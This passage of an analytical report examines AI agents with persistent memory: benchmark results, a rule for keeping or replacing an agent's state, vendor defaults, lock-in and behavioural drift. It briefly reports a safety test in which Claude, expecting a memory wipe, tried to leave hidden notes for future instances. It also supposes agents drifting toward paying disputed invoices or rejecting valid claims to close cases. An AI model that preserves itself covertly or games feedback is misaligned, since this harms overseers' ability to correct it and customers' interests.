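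Bechard and colleagues think memory helps most on the platforms the model learned least about in training. Sonnet had evidently learned GitLab's popular and well-documented API, and it wrote to its folder only three times there. ERPNext is less common, and its tasks often involve odd field names and chains of linked records, so the agent had more to write down. This explains the success results well but the cost results less well, because the largest saving was on ServiceNow, which is widely used. Without memory, the agent could probably work out most ServiceNow tasks, but only after a lot of expensive searching.

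On ServiceNow and ERPNext, the folder grew quickly during the first third of the tasks and then leveled off, partly because of how the test was designed. The ServiceNow tasks consist of 33 types with ten variants each, so an agent soon runs out of new types. An office with more varied work would keep supplying new ones.

The exact figures are uncertain because Bechard and colleagues ran each platform only once, in a fixed order and with one model. They present the results as evidence that accumulated experience helps, not as precise estimates of how much. With this many tasks, a success rate near 80 percent has a standard error of two to three points, so the gain on GitLab could easily be due to chance and the other two gains are only suggestive. The saving on ServiceNow is too large to dismiss as chance.

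These lessons are also probably not firm-specific, since every company that uses ERPNext faces the same misleading setting. What the agent learned is less like knowledge of one haulier's contract and more like the industry-wide skill that Parent found behind most of the apparent return to tenure.

### Learning from corrections at a simulated bank

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) studied an agent that serves customers of a simulated bank, where the work depends on the bank's own rules. Another model plays the customer, and the agent has to search about 700 policy documents for the rule that applies and then make the right changes to the bank's records. The agent attempted 97 tasks four times each, finishing a round of all the tasks before starting the next.

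The experiment had three conditions. In the baseline, the agent can search the policy documents but remembers nothing from earlier conversations. In the verdict condition, the agent finds out after each conversation whether the outcome was correct and writes a lesson to its memory store. In the correction condition, it also receives the correct sequence of actions whenever it fails. Each lesson is a rule of the form "when the customer's situation is this, do that."

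The main experiment used Mistral Large, a model that companies can download and run themselves. A repeat of the baseline and the correction condition used Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model from Anthropic. In a further experiment, each model read the store that the other had built from corrections, without adding to it.

| Condition | Average success over four rounds | Tasks solved at least once |
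|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet's store | 28.9% | 51 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's store | 31.4% | 46 of 97 |

Verdicts raised Mistral Large's success to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Corrections raised Sonnet 5's success to 1.6 times the baseline. These averages include the first round, when the store started empty. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 18, 16 and 23 in the next three, while Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48.

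These gains are much larger than those on the office platforms, but the agent may be remembering answers, since it sees each task four times and each correction contains the answer to a task it will see again. Tablan and colleagues object that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, that the store holds rules instead of transcripts, and that a different model can use those rules. These points don't settle the matter, because the right answer to a case stays the same in a new conversation, and a different model could use stored answers as easily as stored rules.

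Tablan and colleagues' first-round results are a better test of whether lessons help on other tasks, because by the end of that round the store held lessons from most of the other tasks. If those lessons had helped, first-round success should have been clearly above the baseline. Mistral Large solved 9 tasks with corrections and 6 without memory, while Sonnet 5 solved 26 with corrections and 22 without memory. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that lessons from one task seem to have helped little on others. They suspect that each task in this benchmark depends on its own rule, and they make no claim about new types of task.

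The study is therefore good evidence of what an agent gains from remembering cases that recur. A store of remembered cases is valuable for problems like the haulier's surcharge, but it would do little for an agent whose cases rarely recur.

All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system used in the experiment, though they have released their data and code. They ran each condition only once. The feedback in the experiment was always correct, whereas a busy clerk sometimes approves the wrong thing or doesn't answer.

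The exchange of stores has no counterpart in human work. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's lessons than with its own. This was partly because it had the full store from the start, but its 28.9 percent also exceeds the 24 percent it reached in its own best round. Sonnet 5 gained from the notes of the much weaker Mistral Large. With the other's notes, each model succeeded in about 31 percent of attempts at tasks that it had never solved alone but the other had, although one of those figures rests on only seven tasks. In the Danish survey, even a newcomer with ten years of relevant experience needed months to become fully productive. A new agent can start with its predecessor's notes on its first day, though it will not make full use of them.

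### The Continual Learning Exam

The largest recent test of learning agents is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which more than 50 professionals helped write. It has 120 tasks from 89 occupations, and each task is a series of five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the fixes in later versions, then uses that list to diagnose a bug, adapts a fix to the old design, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. The agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next.

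The exam tests 17 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that manages the model's tools and memory. Every agent keeps its memory from one task to the next. In one run, it can submit each assignment only once, while in the other it gets a hint about the type of error and a second attempt if the first fails. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 42.2 percent of assignments in the first run and 47.7 percent in the second. The median improvement was 5.3 percentage points.

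That improvement is not a gain from accumulated experience. The agents have memory in both runs, and a hint and another attempt would help even an agent that forgot everything immediately afterwards. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a matched run in which the agent's knowledge is reset to its initial state before every task.

The scores by assignment don't show whether the agents learned from experience either. With hints, the median agent passed the first assignment in 62.5 percent of tasks and all five in 8.3 percent. Most of this drop would occur even if the agents got no worse, because an agent that fails one assignment can't go on to the next. An agent with a constant 62.5 percent chance of passing each assignment would complete all five in 9.5 percent of tasks. The checklists also get longer at each stage, so the agents may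 have learned something that offset the growing difficulty, or they may have learned nothing.

The choice of harness made a large difference. With the same six models, agents in a harness called Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2 percent of assignments in the second run, compared with 16.8 percent in OpenClaw. Better memory may be part of the reason, but the two harnesses differ in many other ways.

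### When simple records beat memory systems

Many companies sell memory systems that extract, summarize and organize what an agent has learned. In the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues, the simplest alternative worked best, which was to leave the full record of earlier tasks in the context window. Claude Sonnet 4.6 captured 25.4 percent of the available improvement with the full record and 18.2 percent when it had to keep its own notes. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, captured 8.6 percent and cost more to run than anything else they tested.

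Other comparisons have found similar results. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compares 15 memory methods with having the model read a long history, and finds that reading the history remains highly competitive. Memory methods help most when the context window lacks the necessary information or the task is difficult, and no method works well in every setting. Ding and colleagues cite a study of production systems by Wolff and Bennati in which plain retrieval of stored text matched the best accuracy at less than an eighth of the cost of the heaviest memory system.

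In all of these comparisons, the winner can still use past experience, so they are evidence against elaborate memory, not against experience itself. A more worrying result is that an agent with memory can do worse than the same agent with none. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found this with puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few colored grids. They began with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, could solve without help. They then had the model write lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only about half of the 19 puzzles.

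When the model instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same, so the harm came from the repeated rewriting. Repeated rewriting also lowered performance in a larger test of 33 puzzles, where average success was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of rewriting and 38.5 percent after ten.

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways rewriting does damage. The model combines lessons from problems that only look alike, drops the conditions under which a lesson holds, and fits its rules too closely to the few cases it has seen. The invoice agent dropped a condition when it recorded the fuel surcharge without the end date. Keeping the original record avoids this. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between raw records and summaries, the agents mostly kept the raw records and were twice as accurate as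 agents that had to summarize. Agents that were forbidden to summarize did just as well. But a raw record grows with every task, and Zhang and colleagues expect agents will eventually need summaries to handle long histories.

### The shape of the curve

Agents make most of their gains from experience early, as the windshield installers at Safelite did. Whether the gains last seems to depend on how an agent maintains its memory.

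Zhang and colleagues followed four recent models over 400 steps of the grid puzzles. Each model could freely inspect, revise and delete its own memory.

| Model | Success without memory | Highest success with memory | Success with memory at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

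All four models improved at first and then declined. Sonnet 5 kept some of its gain, GLM 5.2 lost all of it, and the other two ended ten points below their results without memory. GPT-5.5, by far the strongest without memory, gained almost nothing even at its best. The table somewhat exaggerates the decline because the highest of many readings usually includes some luck, but that luck can't explain why two models finished well below their results without memory.

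The same rise and fall appears in other tasks. On a simulated shopping site, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent's success rate was 20 percent without memory, 64 percent with lessons from 8 examples, and 20 percent again with lessons from 128. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with Mem0, a widely used memory product, and a fairly small model. After 64 training dialogues, the agent scored 7.1 points higher with its memory than after a reset, but it scored 10.4 points lower after 128 dialogues and 13.9 points lower after 256. Condensing the stored memories to about half their size did not restore the gain.

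Bechard's agent is the main counterexample, since its folder leveled off and its overall results stayed better than without memory. It added notes only when it met something new, and most of them were facts about field names that need no interpretation. Lessons about how to solve puzzles are more abstract, so the agent can more easily distort them each time it rewrites them. A deployer that wants to keep the early gain should probably let an agent add facts freely but limit how often it rewrites general lessons.

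All of these experiments are short compared with a job. At forty invoices a day, the furniture maker's agent would reach 400 tasks in two weeks and 10,000 in a year. The evidence supports a gain over the first tens or hundreds of tasks, but it can't show how much an agent would gain from a year of experience.

### Learning through changes to the weights

Every experiment described so far left the model's weights unchanged. There is much less evidence on agents that learn by updating their weights after deployment. Ding and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Fan and colleagues in which external memory did better than updating the weights, and in which forgetting got worse as the interaction went on. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives a plausible reason. A memory store can keep a new entry separate from the old ones, but lessons learned through the weights are all stored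 in the same numbers, so each new lesson can disturb earlier ones.

Cursor's updates to its Composer model can't show how much one deployer's agent gains from its own work, because any improvement between versions would reflect what the model learned from all of Cursor's customers.

### What a better model or better documentation would supply

A deployer can also improve results without memory, for example by buying a better model. Bechard and colleagues tested several such alternatives on the same 729 tasks. Each table cell gives the success rate and the cost per task.

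| Agent | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6%, $0.78 | 76.5%, $0.28 | 67.6%, $0.46 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with memory | 77.0%, $0.44 | 78.1%, $0.31 | 72.9%, $0.35 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with official documentation | 67.3%, $1.10 | 79.1%, $0.48 | 72.3%, $0.47 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with a simpler API tool | 72.6%, $0.17 | 80.8%, $0.17 | 68.1%, $0.11 |
| Opus 4.6, no memory | 79.1%, $1.94 | 80.2%, $0.50 | 76.8%, $0.72 |
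| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no memory | 78.5%, $0.10 | 79.8%, $0.06 | 73.9%, $0.10 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without memory did slightly better than Sonnet with memory on all three platforms, for less than a third of the cost. Anthropic's larger Opus 4.6 succeeded even more often, but cost more. So on these tasks, switching to either model would have helped at least as much as letting Sonnet accumulate experience.

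Giving the agent a simpler tool could also achieve most of the saving from memory. Bechard and colleagues replaced the terminal with a single tool that sends any request to the platform's API. This cut the cost per task on ServiceNow by 78 percent, compared with 44 percent for memory, and left the success rate almost unchanged. Many of the agent's notes had been warnings about quotation marks in terminal commands, a problem the simpler tool avoids, so part of what the agent had learned was how to work around the terminal.

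Documentation gave mixed results. On ERPNext it raised success by 4.7 points, nearly as much as memory did, but did not reduce costs as memory did. Each page describes one kind of record, its fields and how to create it, which is what the agent needed. On ServiceNow the official documentation lowered success by 6.3 points and raised costs. It is written mainly for people who click through menus, and its API pages list every function without indicating which one suits a common task. The agent spent much of its effort reading and then chose needlessly complicated methods. Good documentation for an agent would look much like the skill files the agent wrote for itself.

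Memory might still help a better model, because Bechard and colleagues tested it only with Sonnet. At the simulated bank, corrections raised the stronger model's score by 14.9 points and the weaker model's by 10.6. Documentation alone was also less of a substitute for experience there. Tablan and colleagues note that the best models solve only about 40 percent of the tasks even when they start with the relevant policy documents. Sonnet 5 reached 49 percent in its fourth round of corrections, although those corrections included the answers.

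A better model can replace some kinds of experience more easily than others. Developers train their models on public text, so a later model may get ERPNext's field names right with little help from an agent's notes. But no developer has the furniture maker's contract with its haulier, so a note about it stays useful with any model until the terms change.

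## When deployers will keep an agent rather than start a new one

A note about one haulier's contract is as firm-specific as a clerk's knowledge of that contract. But the note is a file, so the company can copy it, back it up or give it to a different model. This changes who pays for firm-specific knowledge, who can exploit it and how long it is worth keeping.

### How an agent's skill differs from a worker's

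A clerk who learns about the fuel surcharge has to tell her colleagues before they can apply the lesson, but many agents can read the same note in a memory store. Anthropic lets several agents work in one store at once without overwriting each other, so ten copies could have the lesson before the next invoice arrives. A bad note would spread just as quickly, and Bechard and colleagues recommend treating agent-written notes as untrusted input.

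Companies can collect lessons from agents that have no memory of their own. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), a separate agent reads the records of earlier runs and writes instructions for recurring work such as returns and access requests. On one of the study's two benchmarks, the success rate was 2.4 points higher with a method that may benefit from contrasts between runs than with one that learned only from successful runs.

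Copying a note takes almost no effort, but keeping it accurate takes work. This contrast is the central idea of *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026), which builds an economic model of the memories that AI platforms accumulate about people. Any number of buyers can use such a memory without using it up, but it stays valid only if the person keeps supplying information and the platform keeps processing it. The furniture maker's notes need upkeep too, because somebody has to notice that the surcharge has ended. The work of upkeep depends on how many facts the store holds and how often they change, while the benefit depends on how many tasks use them. A company with a thousand agents therefore gets far more from the same store than a company with one.

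An agent also can't quit, so Becker's reason for employers and workers to share the cost of firm-specific training doesn't apply. The agent earns no wage and can't move to a competitor, so the deployer can pay for all of the learning and keep all of the gain. For this reason alone, companies should be more willing to invest in firm-specific knowledge for agents than for employees.

Agents may interfere with decisions about their memory. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude, anticipating that its memory would be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances. The paper compares the goals designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract, which can't specify the right action in every situation. A deployer that decides whether to keep an agent's notes by reading them is relying on evidence the agent wrote.

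An employee can use an employer's dependence to ask for more pay. When a deployer depends on an agent, the bargaining power belongs to the vendor, the company that supplies the agent's model or platform. The vendor can raise its prices once the agent's notes have accumulated, or withdraw the model.

The closest equivalent to an employee resigning is a change of model, which happens when the deployer wants a better one or the vendor retires the old one. Unlike a new employee, a new model can start with its predecessor's notes, as the exchange of stores at the simulated bank showed. So the deployer has to decide how long to keep the model and, separately, how long to keep what it has learned, which is where most of the firm-specific value lies.

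### A rule for keeping or replacing

A deployer can estimate the value of keeping an agent's accumulated state by adding up its net benefit over the tasks ahead:

*V* = Σ [(1 − *s*) × *g*(*e*) − *m*], summed over the next *N* tasks

If *V* is positive, the deployer should keep the state, and if it is negative, fresh instances are cheaper.

| Term | Meaning | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Tasks ahead that will use the store, counting all copies of the agent | Invoices until the company changes its accounts system |
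| *e* | Experience that is still valid, measured in tasks | What the agent has learned and suppliers have not since changed |
| *g*(*e*) | Gain per task over a fresh instance | Computing cost saved, plus the value of errors avoided |
| *s* | Share of that gain that a new model, better tool or written documentation would supply anyway | Knowledge of the accounts software, but not of the haulier |
| *m* | Upkeep per task | Storage, retrieval and the clerk's time checking notes |

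Staleness enters through *e*. Each task adds one task's worth of experience, and a share *d* of the existing stock goes out of date:

*e*(next) = (1 − *d*) × *e*(now) + 1

The agent's stock of valid experience stops growing when it reaches 1/*d*, where *d* is the fraction that goes stale with each task. If *d* is 1 percent, the agent never has more than about 100 tasks' worth of valid experience. Running it for longer then adds little, even though an agent with memory may be much more useful than one without.

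Chen and colleagues use a similar equation and derive the rate of decay from how fast the subject of the memory changes. In their model, if a person's preferences have a correlation of 0.95 from one month to the next, a year-old memory of them retains 29 percent of its value. Better software can't prevent this, because the person's preferences have changed.

Different kinds of knowledge also need updating at different times. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do office work, recommends updating the agent's record of the current task as soon as a source workbook changes, but testing a revised procedure on several tasks before other agents adopt it.

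The rule so far treats an outdated note as worthless, but acting on one can be much worse than having no note. A formula for the expected cost of a task in Iyamu (2026), in *Activity Frames*, accounts for this:

cost = (1 − *hq*) × *C*(miss)/*p* + *hq* × [*C*(hit) + *C*(verify)] + *h*(1 − *q*) × *C*(wrong) + *C*(write)/*r*

*h* is the share of tasks for which the agent finds an earlier routine, and *q* is the share of those matches that are correct. *C*(miss) is the cost of working out a task from scratch, which succeeds with probability *p*. A correct match costs *C*(hit) plus the cost of checking it. A wrong match costs *C*(wrong) plus the cost of then doing the task from scratch. The last term spreads the cost of writing the note over the *r* times the agent uses it.

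On ServiceNow, an attempt from scratch cost Sonnet 4.6 $0.78 and succeeded 73.6 percent of the time, so each success cost $1.06. Suppose a correct match costs $0.25 including the check, saving $0.81. If a wrong match costs $5 to put right, memory saves money only if more than 86 percent of matches are correct, even before the cost of writing the notes. If a wrong match sends $500 to the wrong bank account, more than 99.8 percent have to be correct. The same store can therefore save money when the agent fills in forms but lose money when it makes payments.

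### The rule applied to office work

The ServiceNow experiment gives real values for some of these terms. The last row of the table also assumes that somebody has to spend $5 worth of time on every task the agent fails.

| | ServiceNow | ERPNext | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 330 | 207 | 192 |
| Computing cost saved per task | $0.34 | $0.11 | −$0.03 |
| Total saved | $112 | $23 | −$6 |
| Additional tasks completed | 11 | 11 | 3 |
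| Total with failures at $5 each | $167 | $78 | $9 |

A deployer who considered only computing costs would keep the notes for ServiceNow and ERPNext and discard them for GitLab. If the notes really do raise the success rate on GitLab, though, keeping them saves money there once a failure costs more than about $2 to fix. That increase could easily be due to chance, so memory probably makes little difference on GitLab.

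These costs include the agent's reading and writing of notes, but not human review. If an employee earning $40 an hour spent fifteen minutes checking each of the 11 skill files from ServiceNow, the review would cost $110 and use up nearly all of the saving in computing. But the folder had mostly stopped growing by the end, so the next 330 tasks would bring a similar saving with much less to review, which makes careful supervision affordable when an agent does a large number of tasks.

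The replaceable share, *s* in the rule, would be large. An agent can't save more than it spends, and Bechard and colleagues found that a simpler tool, without memory, cut the cost of a ServiceNow task to $0.17. If notes reduced that cost by the same 44 percent, they would save 7 cents per task, or about $25 over the whole set instead of $112. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which starts at $0.10 per task, they would save about $14 over the set. That would make *s* 78 percent with the simpler tool and 87 percent with Gemini. Nobody has tested these combinations, and the simpler tool had no file system for storing notes.

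The benchmark is also unusually repetitive. Once the agent has met each of the 33 types of task, the remaining 297 tasks, or 90 percent, are repeats. To measure repetition in real work, Iyamu recorded his own computer activity over 51 active days. Recurring routines that an agent could take over made up only 9.0 percent of the activity, and 7.7 percent in a test on separate data. If the ServiceNow savings came entirely from repeated types, a recurrence of 9 percent would reduce them from $112 to about $11. A single independent researcher is hardly typical, and the work in an accounts office is probably much more repetitive. Still, a deployer should measure how often its own tasks recur before paying for memory.

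Replacing an experienced agent with an empty one that can also learn costs less than giving up memory. Suppose the saving on ServiceNow rose steadily over the first 110 tasks, while the folder was growing, and then levelled off. The plateau would have to be about $0.41 per task for the saving to average $0.34. An empty replacement would then save about $22 less than the experienced agent while its own folder grew, which is a fifth of what memory saved over the 330 tasks. A deployer can therefore value memory highly without needing to keep the same memory indefinitely.

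### Which jobs favor persistence

Persistent agents should do best in work that is repetitive, local, poorly documented and slow to change. An agent can reuse each lesson more often when the work is repetitive, and for longer when the work changes slowly. Local, undocumented knowledge is hard to get from a better model or a manual. The invoice agent has all of these advantages as long as its suppliers rarely change their terms.

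Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares an agent without memory to a person with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but can't form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work, but almost every job has exceptions. A supervisor would have to keep lengthening the instructions to cover them, while an ordinary employee would need one remark, such as "watch that these two fields aren't reversed." Herd adds that an agent without memory has to work out the same problem every time and may fail to solve it the next time. Herd concludes that agents able to learn on the job will have a large economic advantage.

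Average success rates may understate this advantage in repetitive work. Bechard and colleagues tested how often an agent without memory could complete every variant of a ServiceNow task type. Sonnet 4.6 completed about 73 percent of individual tasks, but it completed all ten variants for only 9.1 percent of task types. For the stronger Opus 4.6, the figures were 79 and 40.6 percent. A company can't stop supervising a routine that fails one time in five, so a remembered lesson that fixed the remaining variants could save a person's time as well as a few cents of computing. The study didn't measure whether memory fixes those variants.

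Fresh instances should do best where tasks are standard, rare or sensitive. Standard tasks, such as those on GitLab, leave little for an agent to learn beyond its training. If a company negotiates one office lease every five years, its agent's notes will mostly be out of date by the next negotiation. In sensitive work, the harm from a wrong match can outweigh any saving, and stored information is a liability. A personnel agent that reads a medical certificate on Monday doesn't need to remember it while arranging training on Tuesday.

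Herd's comparison is weaker than it looks in these cases, because an agent without memory is a much better worker than a person with amnesia. It can read a long manual in seconds and start with a curated file of company knowledge. Persistence helps only with what nobody has written down for a new agent.

### What vendors offer and what they switch on

By late 2026, deployers can buy agent memory as a standard component. Google's became generally available in July (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls*), while Anthropic describes its own as a public beta. Databricks' *Agent memory* describes a similar service that lets developers list and delete an agent's memories. The vendors differ most in what their services do by default.

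An Anthropic session has no memory unless the deployer attaches a memory store when creating the session. Sessions can read and write to a store by default, so a deployer that wants a fixed reference file has to choose the read-only setting. A session can have up to eight stores, and each can hold 10,000 memories.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the opposite default. According to AWS's *Memory*, a developer who creates an agent harness without mentioning memory gets managed memory, and must disable it to avoid storing memories and paying for the storage. On each run, the agent retrieves relevant long-term memories and adds them to its context before it starts reasoning. But a memory resource that a developer creates separately keeps long-term memories only once the developer adds at least one extraction strategy, according to AWS's *Use long-term memory*.

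On Google's platform, whether an agent uses a memory service by default depends on how the developer builds it. Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank* explains that agents built from the template in Google's development kit are connected to the Memory Bank service by default, but they still have to make calls to read and write memories.

| | Anthropic | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No memory until the deployer attaches a store | Managed memory on for new harnesses | Memory service connected for agents from the template |
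| Inspection | People can read, edit and export memories | Developers can query records and read or write events | People with permission can view revisions and roll a memory back |
| Removal | People can delete memories and redact old versions | Deleting the harness also deletes managed memory by default | Deployers can set memories to expire automatically |

The entries for Google come from Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* and *Memory revisions*. All three vendors give deployers considerable control, but some of the details could surprise them. Anthropic guarantees to keep old versions of a memory for only 30 days, although it always keeps the recent versions of a live memory. A company that discovers a bad note after six months may no longer be able to see how it developed unless it exported the history. On AWS, deleting a harness also deletes its managed memory unless the developer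 detaches the memory first. Developers also can't choose the model that extracts memories from conversations unless they attach their own memory resource.

These defaults fit the decision rule poorly because they apply to every job on a platform, while under the rule, memory suits some jobs and fresh instances suit others. A deployer that accepts AWS's default for a rare or sensitive task gets persistence without having considered whether the task warrants it, and one that accepts Anthropic's for a repetitive local task gives up lessons it could have used. Anthropic's default seems safer, since a deployer that misses out on savings can attach a memory store later, but one that has accumulated unwanted state has to find and remove it.

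The documentation doesn't report how many agents use memory, and the available figures on results come from customers quoted in Anthropic's announcement. The online retailer Rakuten reports 97 percent fewer first-pass errors, 27 percent lower cost and 34 percent less delay. Wisedocs reports 30 percent faster document verification. The announcement gives no method or comparison group for either claim, and vendors quote their most satisfied customers. The figures are evidence that some companies find memory worthwhile, but they don't show what a typical company would gain.

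### Lock-in through memory that can't move

Suppose the furniture maker's agent has 600 supplier notes, and recreating them would take the clerk 100 hours at €30 an hour. If the company can't take the notes with it, losing them adds €3,000 to the cost of switching vendors. The current vendor can then profit from the clerk's teaching, because it could charge up to €3,000 more than an equally good rival over the life of the contract before the company would gain by leaving.

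Economists call this a hold-up problem. In Becker's example, the clerk and the company both had an investment to lose, but the vendor invested nothing in the supplier notes and would lose only the customer's fees. A deployer that expects this will teach the agent less or, before teaching it anything, insist on a way to export the notes.

Chen and colleagues argue that no established platform will make memory portable voluntarily, because low portability helps it keep control. Their model concerns memories about individuals, who rarely negotiate with a platform, but business customers have more bargaining power. Anthropic advertises portability as a reason to buy, and Google Cloud lets developers access stored memories from outside its runtime. Results from the simulated bank suggest a rival's model could make good use of exported notes.

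A deployer that exports an agent's notes may still have trouble using them on another platform. Some notes refer to the original platform's tools and folders, and a rival's retrieval software may fail to find the right note when the agent needs it. Lessons stored in model weights are the hardest to move because a deployer rarely has the right to take the weights. A company that wants to be able to switch vendors should therefore keep its valuable lessons in readable text and occasionally test them with another vendor's model.

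Greater portability can also have a drawback. In Chen and colleagues' model, wider use of a memory exposes the person it describes to more harm, so that person supplies less new information and the stock of memory shrinks in the long run. Suppliers might react the same way. For example, a haulier may mention a private discount to one customer's clerk, but not if it expects the clerk's note of it to be passed between vendors.

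### Why private and social interests differ

The decision rule counts only the deployer's costs, but other people may bear part of the harm. Let *G* be what the deployer gains from persistence, *H* the expected extra harm compared with fresh instances, and *b* the share of that harm the deployer bears. The deployer keeps the agent if *G* is greater than *bH*. If nobody else benefits, society is better off only if *G* is greater than *H*.

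If keeping an agent gains its deployer €10,000 a year, the expected harm is €15,000, and the deployer bears 40 percent of that harm, the deployer comes out €4,000 ahead and keeps the agent. Everyone else loses €9,000, so society is €5,000 worse off. The deployer's interests conflict with society's whenever the gain is larger than the deployer's share of the harm but smaller than the total harm.

Only the furniture maker loses money if it overpays the haulier, so it has every reason to prevent that. But if a false account number in the agent's notes diverts a payment, the real haulier may also wait months for its money. Customers can suffer when an agent retains personal details, or when it has learned to reject valid claims because rejections close cases quickly.

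Some of these drawbacks of persistence even benefit the deployer. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, describe a customer who disputes a decision such as a refused loan. The company cites archived conversations, while the customer has no comparable record. Dorri and Zwick argue that the company has power over the customer even if it never misuses its records. Their argument is conceptual, and they have not measured the effect.

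In Chen and colleagues' model of a related gap, a platform sells access to a memory about a person, and potential buyers' valuations are spread evenly between zero and one. If the platform sells to a share *n* of them, its revenue is proportional to *n*(1 − *n*), which is highest when *n* is one half. Each use also causes harm λ to the person described. If the platform owes that person nothing, it serves half the market however large λ is. The best share for society is 1 − λ, so with a harm of 0.7, the platform serves 50 percent of the market when it should serve 30.

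But with a harm of 0.2, society would want the platform to serve 80 percent, and its high price excludes too many buyers. So a platform can ignore harm and still allow too little use. A deployer that runs an agent for its own work isn't limiting access to keep a price high, so it will usually err toward too much persistence.

Outsiders can also benefit when a deployer keeps an agent, which would have the opposite effect. An agent that already knows a supplier's terms might pay it faster. These benefits are probably small and easy to notice, so suppliers and customers can reward the deployer with more business. The harms are more likely to be rare, delayed and hard to trace to a particular note. Liability would make deployers bear more of these harms, but only if an injured supplier could prove that the agent's accumulated state caused the loss.

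### Whether model upgrades keep tenure short

Long-lived agents may turn out to be rare because models improve so fast. Bechard and colleagues ran their memory experiment on Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Researchers publishing later that year were already testing Sonnet 5. If a deployer started with an empty memory store at each upgrade, its agent would have only months of experience.

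Switching to a better model can also be worth more than keeping an agent's memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one example on ServiceNow, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was another. Without memory, GPT-5.4 matched the success rate of Sonnet 4.6 with memory, at $0.20 per task instead of $0.44. If such upgrades become available several times a year, persistence looks like a temporary substitute for a better model.

This argument is strongest for agents that handle few cases. An agent that handles 20 insurance claims a month would see only 80 in the four months before an upgrade, perhaps too few to learn much. The invoice agent would handle over 3,000 in that time. Since most of the gains from learning come early, learning can be worthwhile for a busy agent even if it will soon be replaced.

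More importantly, a deployer can upgrade the model and keep the store of notes. If the new model reads the old notes, the agent is still persistent, even though the model may have been in use for four months and the store for four years. Rapid upgrades therefore limit how long one model stays in place but do little to limit how much state accumulates. They may even increase the need for supervision, since the new model may interpret an old note differently from the model that wrote it.

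As models improve, notes about how to work around software will lose their value sooner than notes about the haulier's contract. The notes worth keeping should therefore increasingly be about the deployer's own business, and outsiders will find those hardest to check.

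## How behavior drifts as experience accumulates

The notes that make a persistent agent valuable can also change how it behaves. *Drift* is a change in an agent's behavior after deployment that nobody chose or approved. It can happen even if the model's weights never change.

An agent can drift by becoming less reliable. It still tries to do the approved job but gets more of it wrong, as the invoice agent did in October when it paid an expired surcharge. An agent's conduct can also drift, so that it does things it would once have refused or checked first. Suppose the clerk thanks the invoice agent each time it settles a dispute quickly, and the agent writes in its notes that paying disputed invoices works well. It may then start paying invoices it used to hold. Adding a missing date would have prevented the October error, but this second kind of drift could happen even if every fact in the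 notes were accurate.

### Four ways an agent loses reliability

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro et al., 2026) calls the loss of reliability "aging," measures it with a benchmark named AgingBench, and distinguishes four mechanisms.

*Compression* loses details when an agent condenses its records. The agent must choose what to keep before it knows what anyone will ask, and exact amounts, names and limits tend to disappear first while the general picture remains. The invoice agent lost the surcharge's end date this way.

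*Interference* can occur even if the agent loses none of its stored entries. As similar entries pile up, a search becomes more likely to return the wrong one. If five hauliers have surcharges, the agent may retrieve a note about the wrong company's surcharge.

*Revision* errors occur when a fact changes and the agent keeps using the old version. They do the most harm to figures the agent calculates from a series of updates. If a company sets aside €5,000 for repairs and the agent misses one €400 bill, every later balance will be €400 too high.

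*Maintenance* errors follow routine work on the agent itself, such as clearing its history, reorganizing its memory or replacing its model.

To separate these mechanisms, Zhu and colleagues use a program that generates long histories of conversations between a user and an assistant and plants facts in them. In one, the user mentions her library membership number early on, and later mentions those of an uncle and a cousin. The main experiment in the benchmark's revised version has 50 sessions. The user states the basic facts in the first eight, and the agent answers the same questions at ten points between sessions 8 and 50. The next table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with five memory systems.

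| Memory system | Facts missing from memory at the end | Fall in accuracy on facts still in memory | Changed facts answered with the wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw record | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 18 points | 35% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Summaries | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Consolidation by rewriting | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

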